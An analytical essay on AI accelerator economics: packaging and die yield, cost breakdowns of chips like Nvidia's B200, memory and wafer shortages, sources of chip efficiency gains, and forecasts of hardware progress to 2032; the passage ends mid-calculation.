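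TSMC's 98% yield figure for its 5.5-reticle package allows a better estimate of the yield of its planned 14-reticle package. The smaller package can carry up to 12 memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next gen CoWoS roadmap*. If it carries all 12 and four compute dies, a 98% yield means that each of the 16 attachments succeeds about 99.87% of the time. At that rate, 96% of packages with thirty parts would work, compared with 74% at a 99% success rate. But larger packages warp more, so the success rate may well fall, at least in the first year.

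Nvidia's Blackwell generation shows that a new type of package can cause serious problems. The Blackwell B100 and B200 were the first products to use CoWoS-L, which connects their two GPU dies through small silicon bridges set into an organic base. Earlier accelerators such as the H100 sat on one continuous piece of silicon. 3D InCites relayed reports that the dies, bridges and other layers expanded by different amounts when heated, which bent the package and made systems fail.

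TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that a design flaw "caused the yield to be low" and that it was entirely Nvidia's fault. He gave no percentage. Nvidia changed a mask for the GPU die and, according to reports collected in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, redesigned the top metal layers and the solder bumps. The company had planned to ship in the second quarter of 2024 but moved volume production to the fourth. TechPowerUp reported that in the meantime Nvidia made what it called "low-yielding Blackwell material" to meet demand, which reduced its profit margin.

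Epoch AI estimates that packaging failures add about a fifth to the combined cost of the B200's logic, memory and packaging, which implies a package yield of around 83%. That figure fits Blackwell's troubled start better than it fits the yields TSMC reports now. The delay of about two quarters probably mattered more to buyers than the wasted parts did.

Spares can also improve package yield. Common standards for connecting chiplets include extra lanes that replace broken ones, and a designer can add a whole spare chiplet. The spare chiplet takes up area on the base that connects the dies, just as a spare core takes up area on a GPU.

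### Copper bonding and stacked logic

Most current packages join dies with tiny solder bumps, but hybrid bonding joins them without solder. A factory polishes two surfaces on which copper pads sit slightly below the surrounding glass, presses them together so that the glass bonds, then heats them until the copper expands and joins. This allows between 10,000 and a million connections per square millimetre, enough to stack one logic die directly on another. *YAP+* models three main ways the bond can fail.

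Particles are the most damaging when pads are relatively far apart. Silicon is too stiff to bend around a speck of dust, so a particle only 1 µm thick can leave a gap hundreds of micrometres wide, covering thousands of pads. If every particle under a die ruins it, 0.1 particles per cm² would limit the bonding yield of an 800 mm² die to 45%, and a tenth as many would raise that limit to 92%. *YAP+* finds that cutting particle density tenfold reduces particle losses to about 1% for chiplets of up to 100 mm².

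Misalignment matters more as the pads get closer together. In the model, each pad is half as wide as the pitch, which is the distance between pad centers, and a common rule allows an error of half a pad's width. That is 250 nm at a pitch of 1 µm but only 75 nm at 0.3 µm, not much more than the 50 nm accuracy of the best current tools. Misalignment is worse on larger dies, because a slight rotation moves the pads at the edge further out of place.

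Polishing can also leave a pad too low for its copper to reach the pad opposite, or too high for the surrounding glass to bond properly. A 100 mm² die with pads every 1 µm has 100 million of them. If every pad were essential, the failure rate per pad would have to stay below one in ten billion for 99% of dies to bond without a fault. At a pitch of 0.3 µm, the die has eleven times as many pads.

Spare pads help against these polishing errors, but they help against particles only if they are far from the originals, because a spare next to the original usually lies in the same gap and fails with it. In the model, a separation of about 200 µm is enough when a factory bonds individual dies to a wafer. When it bonds two whole wafers, particles leave trails several millimetres long, and the benefit is substantial only above 400 µm. The longer wires needed at that separation can slow the signals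 down.

Bonding whole wafers is faster and usually more accurate than bonding individual dies, but the factory can't choose which dies to combine. If 56% of the 800 mm² dies on each wafer work and their faults are unrelated, only 31% of the stacked pairs would have two good dies, before any bonding losses. With 100 mm² dies at the same defect density, 85% of the pairs would. Large AI dies without much redundancy would therefore have to be tested and bonded one at a time. Graening and colleagues find that testing a stack after each step also reduces waste, since the factory can stop adding good dies as soon as one layer fails.

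## How much of an AI accelerator's cost comes from its logic dies

Nvidia's B200 contains two logic dies like the one in the base case, at $443 each. Epoch AI estimates that the accelerator costs about $6,400 to produce, so the two dies account for about 14% of the production cost and less than 3% of a typical selling price. Lower yield adds little to the price of an accelerator if the designer can buy enough wafers to replace the failed dies. If it can't, it has fewer accelerators to sell, which is a much bigger loss.

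### Epoch AI's cost model of the B200

Nvidia and its suppliers don't publish most of the relevant costs, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value from every range and adds up the cost of one accelerator.

| Part of the B200 | Main inputs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $17,000 wafer, 40–70% yield | $900 |
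| Memory | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue | $1,100 |
| Packaging losses | 65–95% of packages work | $1,000 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly, testing | | $500 |

The last amount is the $6,400 minus the other four amounts. The $900 for logic is between the $886 that two dies cost in the base case and the $937 they would cost at a 57% yield, which is the average of Epoch AI's range.

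Packaging was harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish its prices. Epoch AI started with TSMC's advanced packaging revenue and assigned 70–85% of it to CoWoS. It then took Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, 63–70%, and raised it by up to 30% because Nvidia's packages are unusually large and complex. Dividing the result by 4.5–5.0 million accelerators gives the cost per package. An error in any of these steps changes the estimated cost in proportion.

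Packaging losses are the least certain part of the total, ranging from $420 to $1,700 in Epoch AI's results. By comparison, raising the die yield from 40% to 70% lowers the cost of the two dies by about $570. Epoch AI applies packaging losses only to the dies and memory, because the packaging cost is already an average over working packages. A loss of $1,000 on $3,800 of parts implies a packaging yield of 79%. The earlier calculation gave a slightly higher yield, 83%, because it spread the same loss over packaging as well.

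One outside check supports Epoch AI's estimates of production costs. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 accelerators, a model for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing that amount by the estimated production cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 units, which Epoch AI says matches independent reports. This checks only the total cost of an accelerator, not the share that comes from its logic dies.

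### Logic's share across four designers

The B200 is not unusual. Epoch AI made similar estimates for accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied the estimates by the number of chips each company produced.

| Component | Share in Q1 2024 | Widest range | Share in Q4 2025 | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
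| Packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 11–21% | 10% | 7–12% |

The widest ranges assume that one component's cost is at one end of its 90% interval while every other component's cost is at the opposite end, which is very unlikely. If only the component's own cost varies, logic's share was 12–17% in early 2024 and 10–16% in late 2025, while memory's share rose from 48–56% to 60–67% over the same period. Logic was at most about a fifth of the cost under any of these assumptions, and the rise in memory's share is probably real.

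Logic's share of spending stayed about the same because spending on logic dies grew about as fast as total spending. The four companies spent $3.1 billion on logic dies in 2024 and $7.0 billion in 2025, while their spending on all components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion. Memory accounted for about $19 billion of the total increase.

Nvidia's B300, an upgraded B200, shows why memory's share grew. It has a similar amount of logic silicon but 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB. At $15 per GB, the memory costs $4,320. If packaging costs a third more than on the B200 and 90% of packages work, the B300 costs about $7,700 to produce. Logic is 13% of that cost and memory is 62%, including parts lost in failed packages, which Epoch AI also counts. Calculated the same way, logic is 18% of the B200's cost. By late 2025, 63% of the accelerators Nvidia sold were B300s, and Nvidia accounted for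 77% of the four companies' component spending.

### Memory prices after 2025

Memory will probably take an even larger share in 2027. Suppliers negotiate high-bandwidth memory prices a year at a time, so those prices hardly reflected the current shortage at first. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that when Nvidia opened talks for 2026 supply in May 2025, buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers, and early prices were well below those for 2025. A few months later, a shortage of ordinary memory (DRAM) developed and DRAM prices rose sharply. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains that the annual contracts kept high-bandwidth memory prices from following.

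TrendForce expects the average price of HBM in contracts for 2027 to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). For HBM4, the newest generation, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a range equivalent to $24–44 per gigabyte.

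A separate estimate falls inside that range. The investment bank Cantor heard from people in the industry that the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per GB for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). Others in the market had expected Nvidia to pay $20–24.

These prices allow a rough cost estimate for a 2027 accelerator. Suppose it has two 800 mm² dies on N3, made from $20,000 wafers at 60% yield, and 288 GB of memory at $32 per GB. The dies cost $1,042 and the memory $9,216. With the B300's packaging cost, $500 of other parts and a packaging yield of 98%, the total is about $12,400. Logic's share falls to 9%, and memory's rises to 76%.

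If the logic dies came from $30,000 N2 wafers one year after launch, they would cost $1,674, or 13% of a total of about $13,100. An accelerator can therefore use much more expensive silicon without logic making up a larger share of its cost than in 2025.

### How yield changes the cost of an accelerator

Halving the B200's die yield from 60% to 30% doubles the cost of its two dies, adding $886. That is 14% of the production cost but only 2 to 3% of the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000. Because failed packages waste some of these more expensive dies, the full increase at a packaging yield of 79% is about $1,100, or 3 to 4% of the price.

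The next table repeats the calculation for N2 dies, at $30,000 a wafer, and for a better packaging yield. All other parts cost the same as on the B200.

| Process and die yield | Two logic dies | Total if 79% of packages work | Total if 98% of packages work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4NP, 60% | $890 | $6,400 | $5,500 |
| 4NP, 30% | $1,770 | $7,500 | $6,400 |
| N2 after one year, 56% | $1,670 | $7,400 | $6,300 |
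| N2 with half that yield, 28% | $3,350 | $9,500 | $8,000 |
| N2 at launch, 36% | $2,600 | $8,600 | $7,200 |

Raising packaging yield from 79% to 98% saves about $930 on the 4NP version, slightly more than both logic dies cost. That saving would fully offset the added cost if die yield halved. TSMC reported yields above 98% for its large CoWoS packages in 2026, so Epoch AI's $6,400 cost estimate may be too high for a newly made B200, assuming the same memory price.

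Die yield matters more on N2 because each wafer is more expensive. At a packaging yield of 98%, halving the N2 die yield adds $1,700, or 27%, to the production cost. That is only 4 to 6% of the B200's price, and an accelerator with N2 dies could probably sell for more, since each die holds about 1.4 times as much circuitry.

More expensive memory also makes failed packages more costly. For the 2027 accelerator on N3, a drop in packaging yield from 98% to 90% would add $930 to the cost, almost as much as the $1,060 added by halving the die yield.

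### Yield as a limit on output

These calculations assume that a designer can replace failed dies by buying more wafers. When wafers are scarce, yield determines how many accelerators the designer can make:

accelerators = wafers × (dies per wafer/dies per accelerator) × die yield × packaging yield

This rearranges the formula Epoch AI uses to estimate wafer demand. With 64 dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator, 60% die yield and 98% packaging yield, 10,000 wafers are enough for 188,000 accelerators. At 30% die yield, they are enough for 94,000.

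When wafers are scarce, low yield costs the designer far more in lost sales than in wasted silicon. If a B200 sells for $35,000 and everything except its logic dies costs $4,500, each additional one brings in $30,500 before the cost of the wafer. Raising die yield by one percentage point gives 0.31 more accelerators per wafer, worth about $9,600. If wafers were plentiful, the same improvement would only let the designer buy slightly fewer of them, saving about $280 for each wafer it had been using, less than a thirtieth as much.

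This applies only if logic wafers are the tightest constraint. Suppose the 10,000 wafers could supply 188,000 accelerators, but there is only enough memory for 150,000 with 288 GB each. A die yield of 48% is enough to use all the memory, and raising it further saves money without adding accelerators. If the designer cuts the memory to 192 GB per accelerator, the same memory supply is enough for 225,000, and logic wafers become the limit again.

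Nvidia has considered a similar change. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported in August that the company was evaluating memory stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due after the first Rubin models. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia aimed to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs despite the shortage.

Shorter stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabyte because each stack needs a base die whatever its height, as 박 (2026) explains in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. But an 8-layer stack has a third less memory than a 12-layer one, so it still costs 20–27% less. Such changes reduce each accelerator's performance on work that needs a lot of memory, so a count of accelerators alone would overstate the gain.

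### From a memory shortage to a wafer shortage

Logic wafers were not the main limit on AI accelerator production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of the world's advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm), 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of high-bandwidth memory. A separate Epoch AI estimate supports the same conclusion, with logic at 12% and both of the others above 90%.

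The main bottleneck shifted from CoWoS packaging to memory during 2025. The four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of the year, but only 83–86% from the second quarter, after TSMC expanded it. Their share of memory rose to 97% by the fourth quarter.

If die yield had halved in 2025, the designers would have needed about 20% of advanced logic wafers instead of 10%. Few factories had spare capacity, but AI companies could have outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore calls logic a "softer constraint" in that period. Epoch AI expected the constraint to tighten as accelerators moved to N3.

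That happened in 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main accelerators to N3 at about the same time. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. These percentages include processors and networking chips for AI servers and cover only N3, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10%. They do show that there is little spare N3 capacity. If the yield of all those AI dies halved, AI would need about 120% of N3 output in 2026 to make the same number of chips.

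According to later reports, N3 remained in short supply. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (TechNode, 2026) reports that TSMC was making 160,000–175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter and still couldn't fill its orders. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei as saying in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described N3, N2 and CoWoS as all in short supply.

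TSMC benefits from a reputation for strong demand, but its statements are more believable because it is spending $60–64 billion this year, mostly on advanced processes. In October it told investors that demand exceeded supply, even after it had checked whether customers had the power and money for their data centres, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). On the same day, TSMC's Wei was more cautious, saying he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

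N2 wafers are also scarce, but they limit fewer accelerators for now because most of the 2026 generation uses N3. AMD's MI400 is an exception, with compute dies on N2. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports that N2 output should approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and Wei expects annual output to double in 2027.

Higher wafer prices probably won't end the shortage. TechNode reported plans to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. That would add about $160, or little more than 1%, to the production cost of the 2027 accelerator described above, and few buyers would cancel an order over such an increase.

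New factories will take longer to help. TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional N3 factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张. Until then, better yield is one of the few ways to make more accelerators without taking wafers from someone else. Raising die yield from 60% to 66% gives 10% more working dies from the same number of wafers.

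Phone makers may also give up some of their N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026, or about 109,000 wafers, to AI accelerators would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 accelerators. That is about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, while the formula gives about 19 for a GPU with two large dies at 60% yield. Lower yield could explain part of the difference. The estimate may also include the other N3 chips in a Rubin system, such as its Vera processors and network switches. A forecaster who counts only the GPU dies could therefore overestimate output by up to a factor of three.

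Memory and other parts also limit accelerator output. Chiam and colleagues warn that a designer who obtains more N3 wafers will soon need more memory, and memory makers have less reason to supply it than before. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, which has become about as profitable. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) listed packaging, optical components and circuit boards as further limits on Broadcom's output. Better die yield in 2026 probably let some designers build more accelerators, but others may have had no memory for the extra dies.

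### If sellers' margins fell

Yield has little effect on the price of a B200, partly because Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is about 80% at a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, about 73%, since it also sells servers and other parts that are probably less profitable.

At an 80% margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000, and an extra $900 in production cost is 3% of the price. At a 50% margin, the chip would sell for $12,800, and the $900 would be 7% of the price. At a 20% margin, it would sell for $8,000, and absorbing the $900 would cut the margin to 9%, so the seller would probably have to raise its price.

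Google and Amazon are already closer to this position. They design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so they don't pay Nvidia's margin, although partners such as Broadcom take one. A rise in die cost therefore has a larger proportional effect on what they pay for each chip than on what Nvidia's customers pay.

Margins are most likely to fall once supply catches up with demand. Yield would then no longer limit the number of accelerators, but production costs would have more influence on their price. Buyers could pay much less than today, even if poor yield kept the dies expensive.

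Lower supplier margins would also change logic's share of the cost. If memory fell from $32 back to $15 per GB, the 2027 accelerator on N3 would cost about $7,400 to produce, and logic's share would rise from 9% to 14%. Cheaper wafers would reduce that share. If an N2 wafer costs $13,500 to make, as estimated earlier, cutting TSMC's margin on it from 55% to 40% would lower the price from $30,000 to $22,500. Two large dies with 56% yield would then cost about $420 less.

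## Forecasting how fast AI chips will improve

Logic dies account for only about a seventh of what an accelerator costs to produce, so more expensive silicon would by itself slow AI hardware only slightly. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, also attributes only a small part of the past decade's gains in chip speed to finer processes. But most of the other gains will be hard to repeat.

### How fast chips have improved

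Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Since 2023 this price-performance has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), so it doubles every 1.7 years. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones has the same measured performance in both formats.

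Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Extrapolating from either period alone would produce a badly wrong forecast. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also an average increase of 49% a year.

Almost none of Blackwell's improvement over the H100 came from a finer process. On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the GB200 scores 1.76 and the GB300 2.33. TSMC makes all three chips on its 5 nm family of processes. Part of the gain came from pricing, since a B200 has two large dies but sells for $30,000–40,000, while the single-die H100 cost $26,000 in 2025.

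Sellers' margins also affect these scores. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, but Epoch AI prices these chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that Amazon claims only about 30% better price-performance for Trainium2 than for comparable GPUs.

Other measures have grown somewhat more slowly. Rahman tracks speed at a fixed 16-bit precision in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and Epoch AI tracks operations per joule in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

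| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of a chip | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 40% | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold | 49% | 1.7 years |

Whole systems have improved even more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and their power use 2.0 times. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, and performance per watt by about a quarter. These figures cover a different period from those for accelerators alone, but networks, ordinary processors and cooling probably haven't improved as fast.

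### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Dally has broken down the gains in Nvidia's single-chip performance several times. The slides for *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) cover a thousandfold gain over ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to Blackwell.

| Source of the gain | First 10 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× |
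| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Finer processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Second die | none | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter number formats helped most because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4.

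Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more work. In a talk in Singapore, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) gave the example of a chip that spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and its operands. A single multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

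Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware requires two of every four weights to be zero, which keeps the pattern regular enough to process quickly and doubles the peak rate.

Finer processes contributed 3× over 12 years, or less than 10% a year. Dally notes that metal pitch shrank by slightly less than 3× between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. The two figures may be related. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changes as wires get smaller. Charging that centimetre therefore takes about as much energy as before, and a shrink saves energy on wires mainly by making them shorter.

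The 3× figure probably understates the value of finer processes, because Dally measured their contribution by performance per watt. Nvidia's 5 nm-class AD102 has 9.5 times as many transistors as its 28 nm GM200 in about the same area. Without that density, designers would have had much less room for matrix units and on-chip memory.

The breakdown is also only approximate. Dally's slides give a 1,250× gain in energy efficiency, but the factors other than the second die multiply to 2,400×. Chips that became 5,000 times faster and 1,250 times more efficient must draw about four times as much power, and power draw is another source of speed that can't grow forever.

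### What is left after 4-bit formats

Dally says that "some of the easy things have been mined" but expects several more doublings. Number formats can go below 4 bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per number, because every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would take 2.5 bits, cutting memory traffic by 44%, and its multiplications could use a quarter as much energy.

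A 2-bit format is hard to make accurate because two bits can represent only four values. Nvidia made 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6 by clipping rare large values, which leaves more of the 16 values for the common small ones. Scaling small groups of numbers separately improved accuracy by about another bit. Designers already use both techniques, so a 2-bit format would need new ones.

Complex instructions can improve efficiency by only about 12% more, even if they eliminate all the remaining overhead, which Dally puts at about 11%. Adding dies makes a package faster, but the buyer also pays for the extra silicon, so TSMC's planned 14-reticle package will raise speed per package much more than speed per dollar.

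Data movement leaves more room for improvement. On an old 45 nm process, reading a word from a small nearby memory takes about 5 picojoules, and reading one from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50. Nearly all of the extra energy goes into moving the data. Reading from memory off the chip takes roughly ten times as much energy again. Stacking memory or logic could shorten the distance data travels. But in an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic took most of the energy, so eliminating everything else would at most have doubled its efficiency.

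In 2024 Dally expected a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gave no date. A tenfold gain would sustain the historical rate of 40% a year for just under seven years, until about 2031. Finer manufacturing processes would extend that period.

### What a finer process still offers

When transistors stop getting cheaper, the main reason to buy a finer process is lower power use. TSMC says N2 uses 25–30% less power than N3E at the same speed. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) reports the same reduction from N2 to A14.

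These claims fit the historical record. Dally's 2.5× efficiency gain covers three full process steps, from 28 nm to 16, then 7, then 5 nm. Each step therefore multiplied efficiency by about 1.36 on average, which means 26% less power for the same work.

The electricity savings can pay for the more expensive silicon. A 1,000-watt accelerator that runs for five years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If its logic dies draw 70% of that power and a new process cuts their power use by 27.5%, the owner saves about $670. By the earlier estimates, two large A14 dies cost about $330 more than two N2 dies a year after launch, assuming an N2 wafer costs $30,000.

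How the designer uses the power saving matters even more where a data centre can't get more electricity. GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If each GPU does the same work with 27.5% less power, the site's consumption falls by 11%, which leaves room for about 12% more GPUs. If the designer instead keeps each GPU's power constant and adds circuits, the site can do up to 38% more computation with the same number of GPUs, provided the networks and other equipment can keep up. Designers therefore have good reason to choose the second option, even though it requires more silicon per accelerator.

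### Published forecasts and their record

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) forecasts that GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035. Its model is fitted to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, and transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the progress over that period. The model assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm and that a core needs some minimum number of transistors. The median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033.

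The model uses node names to measure transistor size, which is a serious weakness. On TSMC's roadmap, node names go from 2 nm to 1.4 nm in about three years. Two more steps at that pace would reach 0.7 nm around 2034, but that would not be a physical limit, because the actual pitches would still be tens of nanometres.

The forecast ceiling is also a poor guide to progress in AI chips. It is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second at 32 bits and excludes the matrix units that AI models mostly use. Nvidia's B200 already does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 4 bits with sparsity. The forecast could be right about 32-bit arithmetic while AI chips keep improving.

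Ho and colleagues instead estimated the energy efficiency limit of conventional silicon chips, regardless of node name. They first considered switching alone, multiplying the least energy a reliable transistor needs per switch, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, by the 30 to 3,000 switches a 4-bit operation might take. That gives a limit between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule. After they added the energy used by wires and leakage, their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

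The factor of 200 seems to depend on how the baseline is converted to 4 bits. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If energy falls with the square of the bit width, that equals 2.3 × 10¹³ at 4 bits, and the limit is about 200 times higher. But a B200 drawing about 1,000 watts does only about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule without sparsity, which puts the limit nearer 500 times higher. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit around 2040 from either baseline. The estimate of the limit is uncertain by orders of magnitude, but its central value gives little reason to expect chips to reach it before 2032.

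Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for work on low-precision formats, expects progress to end much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features a designer can add only once, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Any narrower format would trade computing speed against memory use instead of improving both. He also argues that moving data takes up a larger share of a chip's resources as arithmetic takes up less, and that improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.

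The claim about 2018 doesn't fit the price data. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scored 0.63 on Epoch AI's scale in early 2023, so the GB300 offers 3.7 times as much performance per dollar. The scale adjusts for bit width, so narrower formats can't explain most of that gain. New measurements also weaken the argument about memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The index behind that finding accounts for memory and communication between chips.

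Dettmers may still be right that gains are getting smaller. Amazon says Trainium3, which began shipping in 2026, has 30–40% better price-performance than its predecessor. Over roughly two years, that is a gain of 14–18% a year, well below the trend. However, one company's chip is weak evidence about the whole market.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers that AI developers waste most of the performance they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his argument, leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak performance, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Raising the training figure from 20% to 40% would double the useful work from each chip. Dally reports that six months of software tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard benchmark.

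Better utilisation is a one-time gain too. Raising it from 20% to 100% would give a 5× improvement, equal to about four years of progress at 49% a year, and no real program reaches 100%. Fu's reply is a good reason to expect AI systems to keep getting cheaper to run for several years, but it isn't evidence that the chips themselves will keep improving.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings, and he gives no schedule for them. Designing a model for one chip can also make it run badly on others. Patel's example is DeepSeek's model, which suits Nvidia's Hopper chips but runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

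### Development time and AI-run research

Finer processes take more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. If the trend continues, a process that arrives three years after the last one will need about 20% more research effort. Recent processes have also fallen far short of doubling density.

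In July 2026, C.C. Wei estimated that a new process takes five to seven years and said there were no shortcuts. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) quotes him as blaming the long timeline on rising complexity. AI could speed up some stages of process development much more than others.

In a simplified schedule, a new chipmaking process takes six years, with three for development, two for building and equipping the factory, and one for ramping up production. At three rounds of full test wafers a year, development allows nine successive rounds. If AI chose experiments so well that six rounds were enough, the process would take five years. If three were enough, it would take four. Faster analysis wouldn't speed up wafer processing or factory construction.

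In practice the stages overlap, and AI might also help schedule construction and tune machines. But engineers working on a new process can't look up what will work, according to Y.J. Mii, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*). AI would have the same problem with materials and structures that nobody has tried, so it would also have to wait for results from wafers.

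Even cutting process development from six years to four would change little by 2032. A process that entered development now would reach volume production at the end of 2030 instead of 2032, and large AI dies would follow about a year later. TSMC developed most of A14 before AI could do much research on its own.

Chip design is easier to speed up. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years of work. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $900 million, not far from the $725 million China Times gave for a 2 nm chip. If AI did half of this work, more companies could afford specialised chips, and Nvidia could try more designs in each generation. Dally expects AI to take over coding jobs but not hardware design. That seems too confident, since much of chip design is writing and checking code, and simulators can test a design without making a wafer.

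The effect of AI-run research should therefore appear first in software, then in chip designs, and only later in manufacturing processes. A forecaster who expects rapid AI progress should raise the estimate of gains from chip design before predicting that any node will arrive earlier.

### Three scenarios to 2032

The scenarios compare the newest accelerators of 2032 with those of 2026, most of which use N3.

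- **Nodes on schedule.** A14 arrives in 2028 and a successor in 2031. The newest accelerators of 2032 use that successor, three steps beyond N3.
- **Nodes two years late.** A14 arrives in 2030, and its successor comes too late for 2032. The newest accelerators use A14, two steps beyond N3.
- **No further shrink.** N2 is the last useful step, so accelerators get one step beyond N3.

Each step multiplies energy efficiency by 1.36, the average from Dally's figures. In every scenario, better formats, sparsity and data movement also triple efficiency by 2032. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of the tenfold gain Dally expects. After n steps,

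gain in operations per joule = 3 × 1.36ⁿ

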